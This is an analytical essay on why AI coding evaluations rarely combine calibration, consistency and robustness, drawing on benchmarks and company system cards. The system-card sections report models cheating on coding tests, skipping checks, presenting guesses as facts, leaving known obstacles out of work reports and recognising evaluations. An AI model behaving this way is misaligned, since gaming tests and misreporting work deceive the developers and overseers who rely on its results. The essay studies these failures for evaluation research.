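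OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists the larger model, Astra, at $8 per million input tokens, $0.40 per million input tokens cached from an earlier step, and $40 per million output tokens. If an agent uses 100,000 new input tokens, 2 million cached ones and 50,000 output tokens per task, each run costs $3.60. A single pass over the benchmark then costs $1,800, and the full design costs $54,000. Ten models at that price would cost $540,000.

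Evaluators can reduce the cost by running each paraphrase only once. That takes 5,000 runs ($18,000), which is enough to estimate the average effect of rewording but not to tell which failures the wording caused. They could instead keep the full design and use 100 tasks ($10,800), but at a pass rate near 65%, the sampling error would rise from about ±4 percentage points to about ±9.

A substitute for repeated runs that takes less compute would help more. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) tested one by adjusting pass rates for how often an agent broke working code and how efficiently it used its tools. The adjusted rates didn't track measured reliability closely enough to replace repeated runs, though a better substitute may exist.

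Repeating a test also can't replace changing its conditions. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), researchers had three agents improve a program that used flight records. They ran each agent on two models, 52 times per pairing, with the same data, prompt and budget. On records from a different year, the resulting programs kept only a third of the improvement. An evaluator who relied on the 52 repeats alone would have measured the variation between runs precisely but overestimated the gain.

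Cost is a serious obstacle for a university group that wants to test ten frontier models, but it explains missing consistency scores less well, because many evaluators already pay for repeated runs. Mehta's study took 1,750 runs. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic averaged Claude Fable 5's coding scores over five trials. Anyone with the results of each trial could calculate consistency without running the model again.

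### Hidden probabilities and an unclear unit

Many commercial models don't reveal their token probabilities, which rules out some uncertainty signals. Evaluators can still measure calibration by asking a model how confident it is. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, the confidence that four models stated after working on SWE-bench Verified tasks had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.83. An estimate based on how similar tasks had turned out before scored 0.78 to 0.85. *ConfidenceBench* covers 15 frontier models using stated confidence alone, although its questions are not about code.

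Disagreement about what counts as correct is a bigger problem. Calibration, consistency and robustness all depend on how correctness is defined, so evaluators need a single definition to combine them. Rathnasuriya and Yang limited their October 2026 study to classification partly to avoid "unresolved measurement issues in generative code tasks".

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* gives partial credit, and its results show how much a model's success rate depends on how success is defined. Claude Opus 5.5 earned at least 40% of the available credit in 83% of its runs, but full credit in only 26.6%. *Beyond Pass@k* describes a similar gap in a small trial on five tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agent's code passed an average of 80% of the hidden tests per task, but it fully solved only one task in five.

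Evaluators also disagree about how to judge whether code is correct. *SWE-Together* (2026) tests seven models in interactive sessions and measures correctness mainly with an AI judge that follows a fixed marking scheme, rather than with tests. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) tells an AI reviewer that test results don't prove code right or wrong. Both choices are defensible, given how often tests have turned out to be faulty, but a calibration score based on an AI judge is hard to compare with one based on tests.

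The unit is even less clear in long sessions. Mehta's agents took between 10 and 79 steps per task on average, depending on the model, and their consistency depended on what Mehta compared. Claude 4.5 Sonnet varied least in its number of steps, but the changes it submitted were the least alike from one run to the next. Across all models and tasks, variation in the number of steps was almost unrelated to variation in the commands (a correlation of 0.14). Robustness is also harder to define for a session with a user, because evaluators can paraphrase the first request in advance, but later messages depend on what the agent has done.

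### Studies of old models

Results can be out of date before they are published. Paul and colleagues' robustness paper, revised on 24 November 2026, still describes the four models it tests as state of the art, though all are several generations old. The newest model in Rathnasuriya and Yang's study, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, is about two years old.

This delay is partly technical. Several of the signals that Rathnasuriya and Yang tested require switching off parts of a model or training several copies, which outsiders can't do with a commercial model. Paul and colleagues didn't have this constraint, because their method needs only a model's answers. *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, also from November 2026, includes GPT-6 Astra, whose system card appeared in September, and Kadam tested 13 current models. So researchers can evaluate current models, at least when they need only the models' output.

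The delay affects studies of one property as well as studies of several, so it can't by itself explain why so few combine them. It probably adds to the shortage, because a larger study takes longer and the models it tests are older by the time it appears.

### What AI companies report about coding

The companies that build code models could run combined evaluations most easily. They can see the token probabilities, don't pay retail prices and can test a model before its release. Their system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, already cover more than pass rates.

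One example is the test cheating reported in Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, part of which hugobowne transcribes in *Section 4a*. The model cheated on 37.5% of coding problems that had no honest solution, and on 20.0% when the prompt discouraged cheating. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, cheated on 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively. The card also scores six aspects of behaviour during coding, including honesty and safety, from 0 to 10.

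Anthropic's June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 draws on ordinary use inside the company. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises the card's account of 886 sessions and six recurring kinds of failure, such as skipping checks that would take almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. Developers could learn from such reports about problems that a benchmark would miss, but the reports don't show how often answers given with 90% confidence are wrong.

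Security tests mainly measure the ability to attack. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists several tests of finding and exploiting software weaknesses, which is different from writing secure code. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the November card for version 5.2 has a section on whether the model publishes harmful content to public package registries, where developers download shared code. It also describes the model as poorly calibrated about novelty, but that judgement comes from a biology exercise and is not a calibration score for code.

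OpenAI reports similar findings. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the company's card as saying that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. This matters to developers who read an agent's summary instead of its code. The same card notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations, so its behaviour in tests may be a poorer guide to ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Google DeepMind's shorter model card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, lists coding among the abilities its benchmarks cover and gives the results in a table.

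These documents contain useful evidence about trustworthiness. But each company chooses its own tests, so a buyer can't compare Anthropic's honesty score out of 10 with OpenAI's finding about omitted obstacles. Pass rates on public benchmarks are much easier to compare. Digital Applied notes that Anthropic took its rivals' coding scores from their own cards without rerunning the tests.

Even those comparisons can mislead. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials triggered a safety refusal, and the older Opus 4.8 took over partway through those trials. The published score therefore reflects the work of both models.

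Companies also have a commercial reason to favour pass rates. On its launch page for GPT-6.2, OpenAI emphasises task scores and prices, reporting, for example, that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at 5% of the cost. A company can't advertise a lead in calibration for code until its rivals publish scores on the same test, and no company gains much by publishing first. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect, because the launch page doesn't show why OpenAI left other results out.

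### Does testing the code make them unnecessary?

People who prefer to check the code itself can argue that few combined evaluations are needed, because good tests catch faults whichever model wrote the code. Some properties also improve with accuracy, so scoring them separately adds little. Among Kadam's 13 models, the more capable ones wrote more secure and more maintainable code. In *SWE-Together*, models with higher pass rates needed much less correction from users (a correlation of −0.92).

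But the same evidence shows what functional tests miss. On SusVibes, a benchmark of tasks from real projects, frontier agents wrote working but insecure code about four times in ten. Efficiency didn't improve with capability. Kadam also found that repeatedly revising code to satisfy an automatic quality checker lowered the pass rate on HumanEval+ by up to 9.94 percentage points, even though the process included some tests. A team that looked only at the checker's results would have thought the code was getting better.

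Developers who test a model's code also need to know how the model fails. A developer who retried until the tests passed would have wasted money on the 19 tasks where GPT-5 failed all five times. Mehta found that failed attempts at the same task tended to be similar, so more attempts would probably not have helped.

The lack of an agreed unit of correctness is the best-supported of the proposed explanations. Researchers have measured each of these properties separately, so the explanation can't be that some are impossible to measure. But teams that define success differently can't pool their results and have to repeat each other's runs. This makes the cost of those runs a bigger obstacle, especially for robustness. Commercial incentives probably explain why the companies that can afford the runs don't supply the missing evaluations.

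Future evaluations could show whether definitions or cost is the main obstacle. If it is definitions, combined evaluations should appear first for short functions with thorough tests, where people mostly agree on what is correct. If it is cost, they should spread to agents as prices fall. Prices are already falling. OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol came within 0.5 points of Astra on one coding benchmark at about a fifth of the cost.
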